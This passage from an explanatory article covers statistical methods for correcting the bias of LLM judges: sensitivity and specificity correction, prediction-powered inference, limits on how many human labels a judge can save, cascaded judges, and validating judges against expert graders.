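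Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than human marking alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, even in the best case of a true pass rate of 50%. If both are 0.9, the judge helps when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven prompted judges on users' votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and none was accurate enough to help. The small commercial model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

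The correction still removes the judge's bias. In simulations, the usual confidence interval around the judge's raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. On the Chatbot Arena data, the corrected intervals were reliable but 18 to 27 points wide.

Rubrics with more than two scores need more labels. For each of the five correct scores on Wang and Lee's scale, the team would have to estimate how often the judge gives each of the four wrong ones, which makes 20 rates per criterion. With 200 human scores spread over five levels, many of those estimates would be poor.

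### Fresh labels after a shift

The correction fails if the judge's error rates change. Suppose a new generator writes more convincing wrong answers and the judge's specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.65. If the true pass rate is still 60%, the judge passes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4, or 68%, of the answers. The team, still using the old specificity, calculates (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.7, or about 69%. This is slightly less accurate than the uncorrected 68%, and the team would report a nine-point improvement although the true pass rate hasn't changed.

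The judge's verdicts alone can't reveal this, because either a better generator or a more lenient judge could raise the pass rate to 68%. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about pairwise verdicts. If a judge keeps choosing longer answers, comparisons alone can't show whether those answers are better or the judge is biased toward length, but researchers can test this with a few trusted labels.

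The team therefore needs people to mark some of the new text. With 100 bad answers, the margin of error on specificity is about ±9 points, which is small enough to detect a 15-point fall. If 40% of the new answers are bad, people would have to mark about 250 randomly chosen answers to find 100 bad ones.

Error rates can also differ within a single test set. A judge may miss more errors in long answers than in short ones, so its average error rates will be wrong for a generator that writes mostly long answers. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for each group of answers and combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a version of its method for judges whose accuracy varies by type of output. Each group needs its own human labels, which limits a team to a few groups.

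### Combining many judge scores with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses the human scores differently. It starts with the judge's average over a large set of answers, then adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on a smaller set:

$$\hat{\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{Z}_i}_{\text{judge, many answers}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (Z_j - \hat{Z}_j)}_{\text{human minus judge, few answers}}$$

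Here $\hat{Z}$ is the judge's score and $Z$ is the human score. Suppose the judge passes 62% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 of them, people pass 59% and the judge passes 61%. The estimated human pass rate for all 10,000 is then 62% + (59% − 61%) = 60%. The same formula works for graded scores, without estimating 20 error rates.

The method helps when the differences between the human and judge scores vary less than the human scores do. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the judge disagrees with people on only 14% of answers. The margin of error with 200 human labels is then about ±5.3 points, compared with ±6.8 for the human labels alone. Weighting the judge's scores by how closely they follow the human scores reduces the margin to about ±4.8 points, which is about as precise as using nearly 400 human labels alone.

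However, prediction-powered inference assumes that the average difference is the same in both sets, which is usually false if their true pass rates differ. Suppose the human-marked answers come from a weaker generator with a true pass rate of 30%, and the judge passes 41% of them, a difference of −11 points. If a new generator has a true pass rate of 60% and the judge passes 62% of its answers, applying that difference gives an estimate of 51%. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity gives the correct 60%, because the judge's error rates are the same for both generators.

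| What changes on the new text | Sensitivity and specificity correction | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works, often with a wide margin | Works, usually with a narrower margin |
| Only the true pass rate | Works | Usually fails |
| The judge's error rates | Fails | Usually fails |

A team that can have people score a random sample of the current answers should probably use prediction-powered inference. If the labels come from an earlier project, or the team added bad answers on purpose, the correction Lee and colleagues recommend is safer. In both cases, the team should follow their main advice on reporting and give a corrected score with an interval that covers the uncertainty in both the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Readers also need to know how many answers people scored, who those people were, how well they agreed and how often the judge made each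 kind of error. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist for researchers to state whether an LLM judged other models' outputs, labelled text that no model had written, or did both.

### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no debiasing method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

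Suppose every answer either passes or fails, and the generator gets 90% of its answers right. A judge that passes everything is also right 90% of the time, but its verdicts don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A judge that is right 90% of the time or less is therefore no more accurate than one that never reads the answers, although it may still be useful if it makes different mistakes.

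A short calculation shows how useful it can be. Let $r$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. If judge verdicts are free and unlimited, the human labels are correct, and people mark a random sample, then each human label is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

labels used alone. If the generator's true pass rate $\theta$ is above one half and the judge's accuracy is no higher than $\theta$, this value can't exceed $2\theta$. (The calculation leaves out judges so bad that reversing their verdicts would help.) Since $\theta$ is never more than 1, the judge can at best double the value of the labels. It comes closest when it never passes a bad answer, so that all its mistakes are good answers it fails.

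These examples assume that the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers.

| Generator's true pass rate | Judge's accuracy | What 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 271 |
| 90% | 90% | 164 |
| 90% | 98% | 523 |

A specialised judge can avoid the limit if marking an answer is easier than writing one. A small model might get a library's rules wrong on its own, but with the library's web page in its input, it can check whether an answer mentions photo identification. A reference answer or a narrow yes-or-no criterion can also make marking easier. But the judge must still be more accurate than the generator on the answers being evaluated. This is harder with better generators, because they get more answers right and their remaining mistakes are often harder to spot.

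For graded scores, the same formula gives a rough guide. A judge's scores must have a correlation of about 0.71 with human scores to double the value of the human labels. Wang and Lee's judge reached an alpha of 0.438 in its more reliable run. If its correlation with the human scores were about the same, 100 human labels used with the judge would be worth about 124 without it. In tests on real data, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than their theoretical limit.

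### Sending uncertain cases to another model

A trained judge's probabilities can show which of its verdicts are least certain. In CascadedEval, a method from Huang and colleagues, the trained judge marks everything and GPT-4 re-marks the cases where the judge gave its verdict a low probability. They report about the same accuracy as GPT-4 alone for half the API cost, both on tests that resemble the judge's training data and on tests that don't.

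This saves model costs but not human labels, because the team still needs people to check the final verdicts. GPT-4 also produced some of the test labels, so the test may overstate how well it works as a second judge.

A cascade improves accuracy only if the second judge corrects more mistakes than it adds. Suppose a trained judge gets 80 of 100 answers right and sends the 50 it is least sure of to a second judge, including 15 of its 20 mistakes. If the second judge corrects nine of those mistakes and adds three new ones, accuracy rises to 86%. If it repeats 12 of the 15, correcting only three, and still adds three, accuracy stays at 80%.

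Rao and Callison-Burch found that the second outcome is closer to what happens. In September and October 2026, they tested Jev, a commercial model, and Perplexity's Decider, an open-weight model fine-tuned from Qwen3.8-27B. Both return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. They compared these models with the three prompted judges on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of a text and a criterion.

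| | Jev | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judges' verdicts that repeated its most confident errors | 96.0% | 86.5% |
| Expected if errors were independent | 50.3% | 47.9% |
| Largest gain from a cascade over the best single judge | 2.7 points | 1.7 points |

Even these small gains are optimistic estimates, because the researchers used the human labels to choose the confidence cut-offs. More expensive second judges didn't produce larger gains. The cascades were still much cheaper, since the prompted judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the two classifiers.

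Shared mistakes also limit how much a panel of judges improves accuracy. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they all fail on the same answers, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and their agreement makes the result look more trustworthy than it is.

Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may come from the labels. The judges read the researchers' versions of the rubrics, while the annotators followed each dataset's original instructions and may have had scoring habits that neither version spelled out. Training on the annotators' scores could teach a judge those habits. On essays by learners of English, the Decider's best setting matched the human score 51.0% of the time, compared with 14% to 30% for the three prompted judges. Individual raters matched the average of the other raters 51.4% of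 the time. These results are encouraging for trained judges if the Decider wasn't trained on those essays' scores, which are public.

A person is a better second judge than another model when the two models tend to make the same mistakes. People should check some of the judge's confident verdicts as well as the uncertain ones, because a cascade sends only the uncertain ones to a second judge. If the confident verdicts are chosen at random, the team can also estimate how many of them are wrong.

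### Who should do the checking?

Expert time is expensive, so teams may want to compare the judge with cheaper annotators instead. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared prompted judges' scores with experts' scores on persuasive essays, two sets of biology tasks and responses to harmful requests. It measured error as the average distance from the expert score, adjusted to make different scales comparable.

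Giving the judge one complete rubric worked best, reducing the error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline judges, including the open judge Prometheus. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did worse, although separate criteria can make human labels easier to check. Automatic prompt optimization also did poorly, often because it overfitted the prompt to model-written validation examples.

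In some cases, the best judge matched or exceeded the accuracy of non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost. RAND's researchers conclude that such judges can replace or assist non-expert graders in large evaluations. However, the comparison with non-experts was a small pilot, and matching them is a low standard for biology answers that need specialist knowledge. The researchers advise teams to validate their judges against experts in the relevant field before relying on the judges' grades.

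A team with only one expert can use a version of the alt-test. The expert and several non-experts score the same small set of answers, and the team checks whether the judge or each non-expert is closer to the expert. Calderon and colleagues warn that careless or unqualified non-experts would make almost any judge look good, so the team should publish the non-experts' scores and qualifications. The result also depends on one expert's opinion. If a second expert scored even part of the set, the team could see how much the two experts disagree.
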